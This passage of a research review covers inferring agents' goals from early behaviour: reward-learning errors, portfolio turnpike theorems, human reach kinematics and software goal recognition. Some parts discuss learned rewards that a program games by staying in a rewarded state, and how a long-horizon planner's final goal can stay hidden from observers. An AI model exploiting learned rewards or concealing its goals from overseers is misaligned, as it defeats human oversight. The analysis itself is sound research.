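### Predicting behaviour in situations not yet seen

An observer may want to know an agent's goal mainly to predict what the agent will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that knowing the objective is not always enough, because the agent also acts on its beliefs about how the world works. The paper considers an agent whose beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it, and examines which decisions the observer can rule out when something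 in that environment changes.

Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Two patients in five have a certain blood-pressure status. Overall, treatment 1 succeeds for 60 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 percent, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. Suppose a second drug gives every patient that status. They construct two models of the disease that agree on everything observed before this change. Under the first, treatment 1 would then succeed for 80 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent, while under the second, the rates would be 40 percent for treatment 1 and 80 percent for treatment 0. An observer who knows that the AI's goal is to cure patients still can't tell which treatment it will choose, because it could be using either model.

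The observer can do better if the new situation was already common. Write p for the share of patients who already had the status, and s₁ and s₀ for the success rates of the two treatments among them. In the simplest case of the theorem, with no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if and only if

p s₁ > p s₀ + (1 − p).

The left-hand side assumes that treatment 1 would fail for every patient whose response to the new status nobody has seen, and the right-hand side assumes that treatment 0 would work for all of them. With success rates of 80 percent for treatment 1 and 50 percent for treatment 0, the condition holds if p is 90 percent (0.72 against 0.55) but not if p is 70 percent (0.56 against 0.65).

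An observer watching a long accumulation faces the worst case. The agent has not yet reached the final stage, in which it converts its machines into whatever it wants, so p is close to zero and the condition can't hold for any pair of decisions. However, the theorem allows the agent to believe anything consistent with its past behaviour. An observer who knows the technology independently, and has good reason to think the agent knows it too, can exclude many of these beliefs and predict more.

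### Mistaking means for ends

Observers of accumulation are especially likely to mistake a means for an end, an error that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). In their first example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will keep serving her vegetables when she would prefer a healthier kind of ice cream.

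The formal example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it enters a state that is only a means to its final goal, where it loses 1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the final goal, which gives a large reward M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy is always to move on. An average cycle lasts 17 steps, with 15 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The agent earns 19 per cycle, or about 1.12 per step. A state's value is the total future reward it leads to, compared with the long-run average. The means has a negative reward but a high value, because the reward of 20 is only one step away. The table gives each state's reward and its value relative to the common state.

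| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 16.8 |
| End | 20 | 18.9 |

Suppose an observer tries to learn the rewards from a person's choices between single steps. A common method assumes that people choose according to the rewards they receive in the steps being compared. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people also consider the value of the state they end up in. They prove that the method then learns the values, up to a constant, and treats them as rewards. When people compare longer sequences, it learns a mixture of rewards and values.

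An agent trained on the learned rewards never reaches the end. It collects 16.8 per step by staying at the means, whereas the full cycle would average only 2.1. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. The learned reward is still highest at the end, so an observer who checked only the ranking of the last two states would not notice the problem.

With these numbers, the agent stays at the means even if the learned reward is only 13 percent value and 87 percent true reward. Just 0.2 percent value is enough if M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000. By the theorem, any fixed degree of mixing leads to the worst outcome once M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect other environments to be vulnerable if the agent can't reach the rewarding state often and can remain in or return to a valuable but unrewarding state as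 often as it likes.

They find a similar pattern in 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, in which programs played Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the program stayed there indefinitely.

Rewards for progress can be harmless. In the earlier example of the two agents, rewards along the way had the same effect as a single reward at the end because the agent gained for every advance and lost as much for every retreat. Under such a rule, the program would earn nothing by waiting on the ladder. The learned reward went wrong because the program received it repeatedly for being on the top rung.

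A plan with a terminal goal has both vulnerable features in an extreme form, since the end comes only once and the agent can accumulate the means for years. The earlier planner who wants bicycles builds only machines for the first 18 years of a 20-year plan. It values each machine only for the bicycles that the machine and its copies will eventually make, but an observer who treats value as reward would conclude that it wants machines. An assistant trained on that conclusion would keep building machines when the planner wanted to switch to bicycles. The observer would reach the same conclusion about a planner who wanted shoes.

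## Investors: shared portfolios and recoverable preferences

Financial economists have proved that long-term investors with different final preferences start with nearly the same portfolio, and that an observer can work out an investor's final preferences from a record of the investor's wealth. The two results are compatible, but the observer may need extremely accurate records.

### The portfolio turnpike

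Suppose an investor divides wealth between a bank deposit paying interest r and shares with volatility σ. The Sharpe ratio θ is the average return on shares above the deposit rate, divided by σ. The investor's utility U(x) depends only on wealth x on a fixed final date. Relative risk aversion, −xU″(x)/U′(x), measures the dislike of gambles that are proportional to wealth. If it equals γ at every level of wealth, the investor has power utility and always keeps a fraction θ/(σγ) of wealth in shares.

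In this example, r = 3 percent, θ = 0.3 and σ = 20 percent. Ben has power utility with γ = 3, so he always keeps half his wealth in shares. Anna applies the same utility function to wealth above 500,000 and must finish with at least that much. She deposits enough to guarantee the minimum and invests the rest as Ben would. The table shows her portfolio if she has a million today.

| Years to go | Anna's wealth in shares | Ben's |
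|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 31.5% | 50% |
| 30 | 39.8% | 50% |
| 60 | 45.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 48.8% | 50% |

Bian and Zheng quote an explanation by John Cox and Chi-fu Huang in *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model*. When interest rates are positive, a payoff with an upper limit costs very little today if it is due far in the future. A long-term investor therefore spends nearly everything on payoffs that have no upper limit, and only preferences at great wealth matter. Anna's relative risk aversion is very high just above 500,000 but approaches 3 as her wealth grows. Huberman and Ross (1983) showed in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions* that the best investment policy converges as the horizon lengthens if and only if relative risk aversion converges as wealth increases, though the "if" part needs important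 qualifications.

Bian and Zheng also bound the remaining difference. If A(τ, x) is the amount that an investor with wealth x and τ years to go holds in shares, then under suitable conditions

|A(τ, x) − θx/(σγ)| ≤ D(x) e^(−cτ),

where γ is now the limit of relative risk aversion at great wealth, c is a positive constant and D(x) depends on wealth. For Anna the difference is exactly 250,000 e^(−0.03τ), which halves only once every 23 years. Dybvig, Rogers and Back (1999), in *Portfolio Turnpikes*, criticise the theorems on this ground, since convergence often takes too long to be relevant.

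Anna and Ben also differ from the planners who want shoes and electricity, because their paths may never separate. If both become very rich, Anna's minimum hardly matters even on the last day. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) proves turnpike theorems for markets where investors can't insure against every risk. When the power investor has γ = 1, the two investors' wealth is likely to stay proportionally close over the whole horizon. For other values of γ, the theorems cover only a fixed opening period. An observer may therefore never see the effect of some final preferences unless the investor does badly.

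### What sets the rate

Interest rates and expected returns change over time in real markets. *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (Yamamichi, 2025) derives convergence rates under these conditions. It assumes that γ is at least 1 and that the market is complete, meaning investors can buy a separate payoff for every possible outcome.

Two things determine the rate. One is P_T, today's price of a bond that pays 1 at the horizon T. The other is how quickly the investor's utility comes to resemble power utility. Compare the final wealth x that a power investor would choose with what the other investor would choose at the same marginal utility, and suppose the gap grows no faster than x^β, with β at least 0 and below 1. The difference between the amounts that the two investors initially hold in shares then shrinks at least as fast as

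P_T^(1−β).

Anna's gap is a constant 500,000, so β is 0. If the gap grew with the square root of wealth, β would be ½, and with constant interest of 3 percent the bound would halve every 46 years instead of every 23. The theorem applies only if the bond price approaches zero. With no interest, Anna would keep 25 percent in shares at every horizon.

Part of an investor's portfolio is what the investor would hold if current conditions were permanent, and the rest hedges against changes in those conditions. Yamamichi proves the same rate for both parts, although the result for the hedge requires a more specific model of interest rates.

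When a fund invests for several people, most of their preferences can be hard to infer from its portfolio. If the manager divides the final wealth efficiently among members with different power utilities, the fund's portfolio converges to the one its least risk-averse member would choose. Guasoni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about retirement funds with a target date. But convergence can be extremely slow. For a fund whose two least risk-averse members have γ = 2 and γ = 3, Yamamichi's bound is P_T^(1/3), which halves every 69 years at 3 percent interest. If each member instead receives a fixed proportion of the final wealth, the bound halves about every 23 years.

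### Recovering preferences from one path

In *Recovery of preferences from observed wealth in a single realization*, Dybvig and Rogers (1997) prove that an observer can infer an investor's preferences over final wealth from a single path of that investor's wealth. The market must be complete, and the observer must know the probabilities that govern returns. They prove this for a binomial market, where prices move in one of two ways at each step, and for a continuous-time market.

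A small binomial example shows how recovery can work. Each month the market rises with probability 0.6 or falls with probability 0.4. There is no interest, and a claim that pays one dollar after a rise costs 50 cents, as does one that pays after a fall. The investor's current wealth must then be the average of its two possible values next month.

Suppose the investor plans for two months, the market rises twice, and the observer sees wealth go from 100 to 110 to 125. From this one path, the observer can work out what the investor would have had in every other outcome. A fall in the first month would have left 90, since 100 is the average of 110 and 90. A rise followed by a fall would have left 95, since 110 is the average of 125 and 95. A fall followed by a rise has the same price and probability as a rise followed by a fall, so it would also have left 95. Two falls would therefore have left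 85, since 90 is the average of 95 and 85.

The investor buys each payoff until its marginal utility is proportional to its price divided by its probability. Replacing a rise with a fall multiplies this ratio by 1.5, so marginal utility is 1.5 times as high at a payoff of 95 as at 125, and 1.5 times as high again at 85. Relative risk aversion is therefore about 1.5 between 95 and 125 and about 3.6 between 85 and 95, which means the investor is much more cautious at lower payoffs.

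Each step from the observed path to an unobserved outcome magnifies errors. If the observer misreads the last figure as 126, the estimate rises from 3.6 to 4.6. In a longer plan where the market rises every month, the observer can work out what the investor would have had left after ten falls, but the calculation magnifies independent random errors in the readings about 25,000 times.

The observer in this example also has to watch until the end. After 30 months of a 60-month plan, the observer knows the 31 possible levels of wealth for that date, which isn't enough to determine the 61 possible final levels. In a continuous-time market with constant conditions, a perfect record of any period is enough in principle. Prices fluctuate constantly, so even a short record shows in great detail how the investor's wealth responds to them. But the calculation is even more sensitive to errors.

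### How much the horizon hides

In a complete market, wealth at any time is the price of the investor's final payoff. If H_t is the price of a dollar in a particular outcome at time t divided by its probability, and X_t is wealth, then

X_t = E_t[H_T X_T] / H_t,

where E_t is the average over what may still happen. This averaging blurs any preference that depends on the exact level of final wealth. Bian and Zheng's formulas show that the blur is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviation θ√τ. To recover the final preferences, the observer has to reverse it.

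Suppose two investors differ only in their final wealth. The first has γ = 1, and the second's final wealth swings between 10 percent above and 10 percent below the first's as the market does better. The table shows, for θ = 0.3, how much an observer would have to magnify the difference in their current wealth to recover the difference in their final wealth.

| Years to go | One ripple per doubling of wealth | One ripple per tenfold increase |
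|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 110 million times | 5 times |
| 20 | More than 10³¹ times | 800 times |

Five years before the end, an observer could therefore hope to learn the broad shape of the investor's utility but not its fine detail. Anna's minimum is much easier to detect, because averaging doesn't change a constant and only discounting makes it smaller.

Dybvig and Rogers's numerical results suggest that even a single noisy sample of monthly observations over five years can contain useful information about preferences. At 3 percent interest, a dollar due in five years still costs 86 cents today, so an investor whose plan ends when the record does is far from the turnpike. Preferences are harder to recover from a five-year record taken at the beginning of a much longer plan.

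To compare the two cases, suppose an observer measures Anna's wealth every month for five years, with a random error of 2 percent of her starting wealth. If her horizon is 50 years, the record provides an average of 47 nats of evidence distinguishing her from Ben, far more than the three nats needed for odds of 20 to 1. But Carl, who has no minimum and a constant γ of 3.4, would start with the same portfolio as Anna. Distinguishing her from Carl requires detecting how her portfolio changes with her wealth, and the record provides only about 1 nat of evidence for that. If Anna's whole plan lasts five years, the investor who starts with the same portfolio has γ = 5.3, and the record provides about 6 nats. In both cases, the record provides less evidence if the observer must also use it to estimate the other investor's γ.

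Wealth matters as much as the horizon. If Anna had ten million with ten years to go, she would keep 48 percent in shares instead of 31.5 percent, because she could guarantee her minimum with a small part of her money. An observer learns most about a final minimum from investors whose wealth might come close to it.

An observer can compensate for noisy records by studying many people. Calvet, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences*, use the wealth and risky investments of a large panel of Swedish households to estimate how preferences vary among them. The estimates are more informative about the population than about the final goal of any one household.

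### What spending reveals

Spending can reveal preferences that an investor's portfolio does not. Suppose an investor with γ = 1 for both consumption and final wealth discounts the future at 3 percent a year, and any wealth left after 30 years goes to heirs. How much the investor cares about the heirs doesn't affect the portfolio, but it does affect spending. An investor who sets aside 29 percent of wealth for them spends 3.6 percent of wealth a year, compared with 5.1 percent for one who sets aside nothing. This trace also fades as the horizon lengthens. With 100 years to go, the same preferences reduce spending by only 3 percent.

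Bian and Zheng (2018), in *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model*, show that investment can have a turnpike in such models, while consumption in general has none. An investor may consume little at first, even if they will eventually be rich, so today's spending depends on how they value small amounts of consumption. Investors whose utilities are similar at great wealth may therefore spend differently today.

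Even the investment turnpike requires a condition. Bian and Zheng find a threshold for risk aversion, never above 1, that depends on the Sharpe ratio, the interest rate and the discount rate. Investment has a turnpike if, at great wealth, risk aversion over final wealth is below this threshold or risk aversion over consumption is at or below it. The lower of the two risk aversions then determines the limiting portfolio. If neither condition holds, the amount in shares generally approaches a nonlinear function of wealth, although it can still approach a constant fraction of wealth if the utility of consumption is a power function.

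In one of their numerical examples, the threshold is ½, and the investor's risk aversion is ⅓ for final wealth and ⅔ for consumption. An investor who cared only about final wealth would borrow to hold shares worth 3 times their total wealth, and one who cared only about consumption would hold shares worth 1.5 times their wealth. The actual portfolio lies between the two, so we can work out from it how much of the investor's wealth is for the final date.

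| Years to go | Shares as a multiple of wealth | Wealth set aside for the final date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 | 74% |
| 10 | 1.75 | 17% |
| 25 | 1.67 | 12% |
| 50 | 1.81 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.50 | 66% |
| 200 | 2.98 | 99% |

With a year to go, the investor has little time left to consume and sets aside most of the money for the final date, but with 25 years to go, most of it is for consumption. Over very long horizons, this unusually bold investor expects so much growth that almost all of the money is again for the final date. Beyond about 25 years, a longer horizon therefore makes the final preference more visible, which reverses the usual pattern.

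Dybvig and colleagues find that convergence also fails when investors withdraw money for consumption. Suppose Anna has no final minimum but needs at least 10,000 a year. At 3 percent interest, guaranteeing this forever requires a deposit of 333,000. With a million today and a very distant horizon, she would keep 33 percent in shares, and lengthening the horizon further would not bring her closer to Ben's 50 percent.

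Spending alone is also limited evidence of an investor's preferences. Cox, Hobson and Obłój (2011) prove in *Utility theory front to back* that when there is no risky asset, infinitely many utility functions fit the same spending. With no interest, for example, a person with γ = 1 and a discount rate of 3 percent spends 3 percent of wealth a year, and so does a person with γ = 3 and a discount rate of 9 percent. If both can buy shares, the first will keep three times as large a fraction of wealth in them as the second. Cox and colleagues show that if an investor maximises utility, their spending and investment must together satisfy a particular differential equation, so an observer who sees both can also check whether the investor is optimising.

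### Unknown beliefs and other kinds of goal

Dybvig and Rogers assume that the observer knows the probabilities of returns and that the investor believes them too. Without this assumption, the observer can infer much less from a portfolio. Someone who keeps half of their wealth in shares with a volatility of 20 percent might have γ = 3 and expect shares to earn 6 percent more than deposits, or have γ = 1.5 and expect 3 percent more. Cuoco and Zapatero (1996), in *On the Recoverability of Preferences and Beliefs in Financial Models*, prove that if the investor cares only about wealth at a single final date, any well-behaved utility function can explain the investor's choice when paired with some set of beliefs.

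Spending along the way again helps an observer infer preferences. In *On the Recoverability of Preferences and Beliefs*, Cuoco and Zapatero (2000) show that consumption over time restricts utility and beliefs jointly. At most one combination of the two fits if the market's future depends only on its present state and the observer considers only investors whose absolute risk aversion, −U″/U′, becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero.

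Private information causes a similar ambiguity. *Recovering the payoff structure of a utility maximizing agent* considers an insider with exponential utility, whose private information affects behaviour just as an additional random payoff at the end would. An observer who recovered that payoff from the insider's wealth could not tell whether the insider had better information or different interests.

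Outside finance, an observer would rarely have a complete list of prices for future outcomes. When markets move, the observer can also see how an investor responds to gains and losses. A planner in a perfectly predictable economy faces no such shocks, so the observer can learn about its attitude to risk only from what it builds and consumes.

The investors so far have differed in how they value money, but a final goal may also be to buy a particular good. Suppose two savers with γ = 3 will spend everything on the last day, one on shoes and the other on electricity. Shares in a shoe company move one for one with the price of shoes, and shares in a power company do the same with electricity. To protect against a price rise, each saver holds extra shares in the relevant company worth 1 − 1/γ, or two thirds, of their wealth. If price changes are permanent, they hold these extra shares from the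 first day, however long the horizon, and an observer can easily tell the savers apart. If price changes fade with a half-life of two years, the extra holding ten years before the end is only 2 percent of wealth. With γ = 1, the extra holding is zero and the savers' portfolios are identical.

An industrial planner that makes its own shoes doesn't face their market price, so it has a similar reason to reveal its goal early only if shoe production faces a lasting risk that the planner can insure against now, such as a permanent shortage of rubber.

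## Human reaching: reading the next aim from a shared first step

A person has to reach for a bottle and grasp it whether they intend to drink from it or pour from it. Psychologists have recorded hundreds of such reaches to find out whether this shared first step already differs depending on what comes next, and whether onlookers can tell. Of all experiments with people, these are the closest in design to inferring a goal from the start of a plan.

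### Preparing for the next act

*The visible face of intention* (Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues, 2014) traces this research back to an experiment in which Marteniuk and colleagues asked people to grasp a disk and then either fit it carefully or throw it. People spent longer slowing their hand as they reached for the disk when they were going to fit it. Marteniuk and colleagues proposed that the more precision an action needs, the longer its deceleration phase.

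The grip can also differ depending on what comes next. People who are about to pour from a bottle hold it higher than people who are only going to lift it. They also extend their middle and ring fingers more than people who are going to move, throw or pass it. Changing grip in mid-air is awkward, so it helps to grasp the bottle in a way that suits the next act.

### Drinking or pouring

In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) measured these differences. They asked 17 people to grasp a glass bottle, either to pour water into a small glass or to drink from the bottle. Infrared cameras tracked 20 markers on the hand 100 times a second. For each of 512 reaches, they calculated 16 features, such as the speed and height of the wrist, the gap between thumb and index finger, and the tilt of the back of the hand. They sampled each feature at every tenth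 of the reach and stopped once the hand had closed on the bottle, before the lift.

A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, identified the aim of 92.3 percent of the reaches when tested on cases left out of its training.

That accuracy is for the whole reach. Cavallo and colleagues do not report accuracy for each tenth of it, so it is unclear how early the classifier could have succeeded. They do report the three features that best predicted the answers of people who watched clips of the reaches: the sideways position of the wrist halfway through, its height at 70 percent of the reach and the tilt of the hand at 80 percent. The reaches in those clips lasted 1.05 seconds on average, so these features appeared about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 seconds before the end.

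The classifier might do less well with a person whose reaches it wasn't trained on. In *Doing It Your Way*, Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2016) used a program to sort 461 reaches by similarity, without information about who made them. People had reached for a bottle to pour, to drink or to place it in a box. The program found two or three styles for each aim, and in all but four cases it put a person's reaches for the same aim into the same group. A classifier trained on other reaches by the same person can therefore learn that person's habits. The participants also repeated each aim ten times in a row, which may have made their movements more uniform than in everyday life.

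### What observers could tell

Cavallo and colleagues then showed new participants clips of the reaches, each ending when the fingers touched the bottle. The observers chose between drinking and pouring and rated their confidence. The researchers summarised the answers with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that an observer rates a randomly chosen drinking clip as more likely to be drinking than a randomly chosen pouring clip. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

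The first 18 observers saw 100 representative clips, the ones closest to the average reach for their aim, and scored 0.61. A second group of 17 saw 256 clips, half of all the recordings, and scored 0.53. They were right 51.9 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. On the 100 representative clips among the 256, they did about as well as the first group.

The researchers used the first group's answers to build a decision tree that predicts what an observer will say. For example, if the wrist is less than about 14 centimetres above the table at 70 percent of the reach, observers tend to answer "pour". To choose clips for a third group, they applied the tree to the unused half of the recordings and picked the 100 for which it predicted the most correct answers. The third group was right 67.7 percent of the time, close to the predicted 69.7 percent.

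This result confirms that the researchers understood which cues people use. It is much weaker evidence of how well people read ordinary reaches, because only someone who already knows the aims can select the clips in which the cues indicate the correct aim. For the 256 clips shown to the second group, the tree predicted an accuracy of only 54.9 percent. If the other half of the recordings was similar, the predicted accuracy for the 156 clips left out was about 45 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

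A higher figure from a brain-imaging study also depends on this selection. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (Koul, Cavallo and colleagues, 2018), observers were right 74 percent of the time for drinking and 73 percent for pouring. The study used the 90 clips from the 2016 recordings for which the tree predicted the highest accuracy, about 70 percent. The observers also saw five clips in a row with the same aim before giving a single answer. If each clip had independently given them the right answer 70 percent of the time, a majority of the five would have been right 84 percent of the time, so the observers gained little from the extra clips.

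Observers did no better than chance in a more natural setting. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, filmed four actors from across a table as they grasped one of four cups, either to drink from it or to put it somewhere else. The clips showed the whole upper body, with a hat hiding the eyes so that gaze couldn't give away the aim. Thirty people watched 64 clips in a laboratory, and their median accuracy was 50.8 percent. After each answer, they saw what the actor did, but they didn't improve with practice.

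In a larger online experiment with the same clips, 49 people averaged 46.9 percent correct. The data were 25 times as probable if people could do no better than chance as if they could do better. Pure guessing would rarely produce an average this low. Perhaps the observers shared a wrong idea of how people grasp a cup to drink, or a few of the 64 clips misled nearly everyone.

Accuracy also depends heavily on which aims the observer has to tell apart. De Marco, Scalona and colleagues (2020), in *Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding*, filmed one actor grasping a small cylinder to put it into a large box, a small box, or a person's hands held open to match either box. Observers saw only the reach and the grasp. They chose correctly between the large and the small box 85 percent of the time, between the small box and the matching hands 73 percent of the time,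 and between the large box and the matching hands 58 percent of the time. Observers who opened their fingers like the actor when doing the task themselves judged box size more accurately.

These observers had several advantages. They had just performed the same actions, they watched a single actor throughout, and they saw the outcome in a tenth of the trials. Their easiest comparison was also the closest to Marteniuk's experiment, since the two boxes differ mainly in how precisely the hand has to place the object.

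Arcuri, Ardizzi and Gallese (2025), in *Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions*, compared placing a wooden block on a stand with passing it to someone. They selected representative clips, as in the first experiment on drinking and pouring, but the 40 observers still averaged an AUC of only 0.54. Showing the actor's face to a new group of 40 did not change the average.

Some of the differences those observers could see came from the partner's presence rather than the aim. In the clips, the actors were alone when they placed the block but had a partner sitting opposite when they passed it. Even when they only placed the block, they tended to move more slowly with a partner present. The height of the grasp was more specific to the aim. Actors held the block lower when they were going to pass it, probably to leave room for the other person's hand, and a low grasp helped observers recognise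 passing.

### Information present and information used

A reach may contain information about the next act that an observer can't use. In the bottle recordings, the classifier labeled 92.3 percent of the reaches correctly, while people who watched half of them performed close to chance. De Marco and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Naish and colleagues found that people moved differently when grasping an object to eat it than when grasping it to place it, but observers couldn't tell which action would follow.

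The gap is easier to judge in nats, the unit of evidence used earlier. A verdict that is right with probability p adds (2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p)) nats on average. The table shows how many reaches with the same aim would give three nats, or odds of about 20 to 1, if errors were independent across reaches.

| Who judges, and between which aims | Correct | Nats per reach | Reaches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
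| Classifier, drink or pour | 92.3% | 2.1 | 2 |
| Observers, large or small box | 85% | 1.2 | 3 |
| Observers, small box or small hands | 73% | 0.46 | 7 |
| Observers, drink or pour, selected clips | 67.7% | 0.26 | 12 |
| Observers, large box or large hands | 58% | 0.05 | 58 |
| Observers, drink or pour, all 256 clips | 51.9% | 0.003 | About 1,000 |

The true numbers are probably higher, because someone whose style misleads an observer once is likely to mislead them again. The last row may also reflect only chance, in which case no number of reaches would be enough.

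Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure their actors' movements, so their observers' failure can't show whether the information was missing or the observers overlooked it. The researchers leave both possibilities open.

In *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023) selected 60 clips of people reaching for a bottle to drink or to pour. They measured the information about the aim in each clip, and the part of it that each observer used, by fitting one statistical model to the true aims and another to each observer's answers. The height of the wrist, its sideways position and the tilt of the hand carried most of the information. Most of the 20 observers relied on height, relied less on sideways position and largely ignored tilt. They therefore missed the aim in some clips where the movement clearly revealed it.

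The model of the true aims separated the 60 clips perfectly, but this is weak evidence by itself. The model used 64 measurements per clip, and when there are more measurements than clips, a linear formula can nearly always separate any two groups, even arbitrary ones. The 92.3 percent in the earlier study better indicates how much information a reach contains, because the researchers tested that classifier on cases not used to train it.

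Scaliti and colleagues also tested whether people pick up the aim without being asked to judge it. An hour before the judging task, the same observers watched each clip and then classified a photograph of a man drinking or pouring. They answered faster when the photograph matched the aim of the reach. This advantage grew with the amount of information the observer could read from the clip, but not with the amount the clip contained. Information the observer couldn't read in the judging task had no measurable effect on response speed.

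An observer may also notice a difference and misinterpret it. In the first experiment by Arcuri and colleagues, 20 of the 40 observers read the aim better than chance, 13 were near chance and 7 tended to get it backwards. Some of the seven may have been guessing and unlucky, but as a group they took fast movements and a wide grip as signs of passing, when the actors had moved more slowly to pass. Patri, Cavallo and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Disruption of the Inferior Parietal Lobule*, got a similar result when they briefly disrupted a region towards the back of observers' brains. The observers could still distinguish the movements but were worse at linking them to the right aim.

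### A very short time to go

In all these experiments, the reach lasts about a second or less, and the person starts to lift, pour or pass as soon as it ends. The time to go is therefore very short, which is when turnpike theory also predicts a visible trace. The classifier's success doesn't imply that a reach would reveal an aim many steps away.

None of the studies varied the number of steps between the first grasp and the final aim. An experimenter could ask people to pick up a closed bottle, carry it to another table, put it down, open it, and then either drink or pour. If the first grasp still differed between the two aims, the trace would have lasted through several shared steps. If people took a new grip at the second table, they would have little reason to adapt the first one, and the difference might vanish.

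The observers also had the easier task of choosing between only two aims, which the experimenter had named. The actors had no reason to hide what they were going to do.

A reach mainly reveals the physical demands of the next act, which may reveal little about its purpose. Cavallo and colleagues mention an old puzzle about a man in a white coat who holds a scalpel to someone's chest and may be a surgeon or a murderer. Their results suggest that an onlooker could learn something about which he is from how he reached for the scalpel if a surgeon and a murderer would cut differently, but the reach could be identical if both needed the same first cut.

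## Software agents: how early goals can be recognised

Experiments with software agents come closer to testing long plans than studies of human reaching do, because an agent can pursue a goal hundreds of steps away and an experimenter can show an observer any part of its path. Observers often recognise a goal before the agent reaches it, but usually because the paths to different goals have already diverged or because the observer knows the agent's habits.

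### Comparing the costs of plans

Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner proposed the standard method of goal recognition in 2009 and 2010. As Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues explain in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024), the observer compares two costs for each candidate goal. The first is the minimum cost of a plan that contains the observed actions in order, and the second is the minimum cost of a plan that leaves out at least one of them. The lower the first cost is relative to the second, the better the actions fit the goal.

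In the airport hall described earlier, each top corner is six steps from the entrance. Suppose the passenger first steps left. The shortest route to the left corner takes six steps with or without that move, so the difference is zero. The shortest route to the right corner takes eight steps with that move and six without it, so the difference is two, and the observer infers that the passenger is heading for the left corner. If the passenger first steps up, both differences are zero and stay zero until the passenger turns.

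The method can still recognise the goal of an inefficient agent. In an example from Meneguzzi and colleagues, two goals are each three steps away, and the agent takes a seven-step detour to the first. The shortest plan that fits the detour takes seven steps for the first goal and nine for the second. These are four and six steps longer than the shortest plan of any kind, so the observer still picks the first goal.

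However, the method judges a deviation by how much it raises the agent's cost, which makes it weak near a turnpike. For example, when the one-stock agent with a target of +1 has 4.1 units to go, an observer with σ = 0.01 who compares its path with those predicted for +1 and −1 typically has odds of 20 to 1 in favour of +1. But an agent with the target −1 could have followed the same path so far and still finished at a cost only 0.24 percent above its minimum, so an observer who compares costs can reach the same odds only by assuming that agents almost never accept so small a loss.

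*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker method based on landmarks, the actions that every plan for a goal must include. The observer picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks completed. This can mislead the observer during accumulation. Suppose making shoes has 10 landmarks, generating electricity has 20, and five machine-building actions are on both lists. After the agent completes those five, shoes score 50 percent and electricity 25 percent, although the actions fit both goals equally well.

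Gusmão and colleagues also tested language models as observers, on planning problems with about 14 candidate goals on average. Given a tenth of the agent's actions, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B included the true goal in its answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the landmark method. But it named 4.9 goals on average, while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o, an older model, hardly improved with more evidence, including the true goal 44 percent of the time with a tenth of the actions and 45 percent with all of them. None of these figures measures early recognition, because the researchers sampled actions from the whole plan, so even a tenth of them could include actions from near the end.

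### Accuracy by fraction of the path

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) showed observers the beginning of each path in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They simulated pedestrians who walk by nearly the shortest route to one of 24 destinations, such as a classroom or somewhere to eat. A random guess is right about 4 percent of the time. The table compares a neural network that sees only the current walk with a structured one that also sees the pedestrian's earlier walks. The structured network first estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs about which places are open, then predicts the destination.

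| Share of the path seen | Current walk only | Structured network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 30% | 16.5% | 24.1% |
| 50% | 28.0% | 36.3% |
| 70% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 51.5% | 58.5% |

Two other networks did about as well or slightly worse. Accuracy across all four ranged from 6 to 14 percent at a tenth of the path, 28 to 36 percent at half, and 47 to 59 percent at nine tenths.

The structured network's early lead comes almost entirely from the record of where the pedestrian has gone before. A rule that ignores the current walk and picks the pedestrian's most visited place is right 12 percent of the time. For pedestrians who were not in the training data, that rule is right 15 percent of the time, while the structured network is right only 12 percent of the time after a tenth of the path. Someone watching an agent pursue a single final goal over decades would have no record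 of earlier arrivals.

Accuracy is low halfway because many walks could still lead to several places, not because the observers are limited. Doering and colleagues also tested an observer they consider close to the best possible, because it uses the pedestrians' own method of choosing routes. It is right 35 percent of the time at the halfway point, about the same as the structured network, but 93 percent of the time when given the whole walk. The averages combine the ambiguous walks with walks whose destination was already clear, so they don't show how accurate the observers were before the routes diverged.

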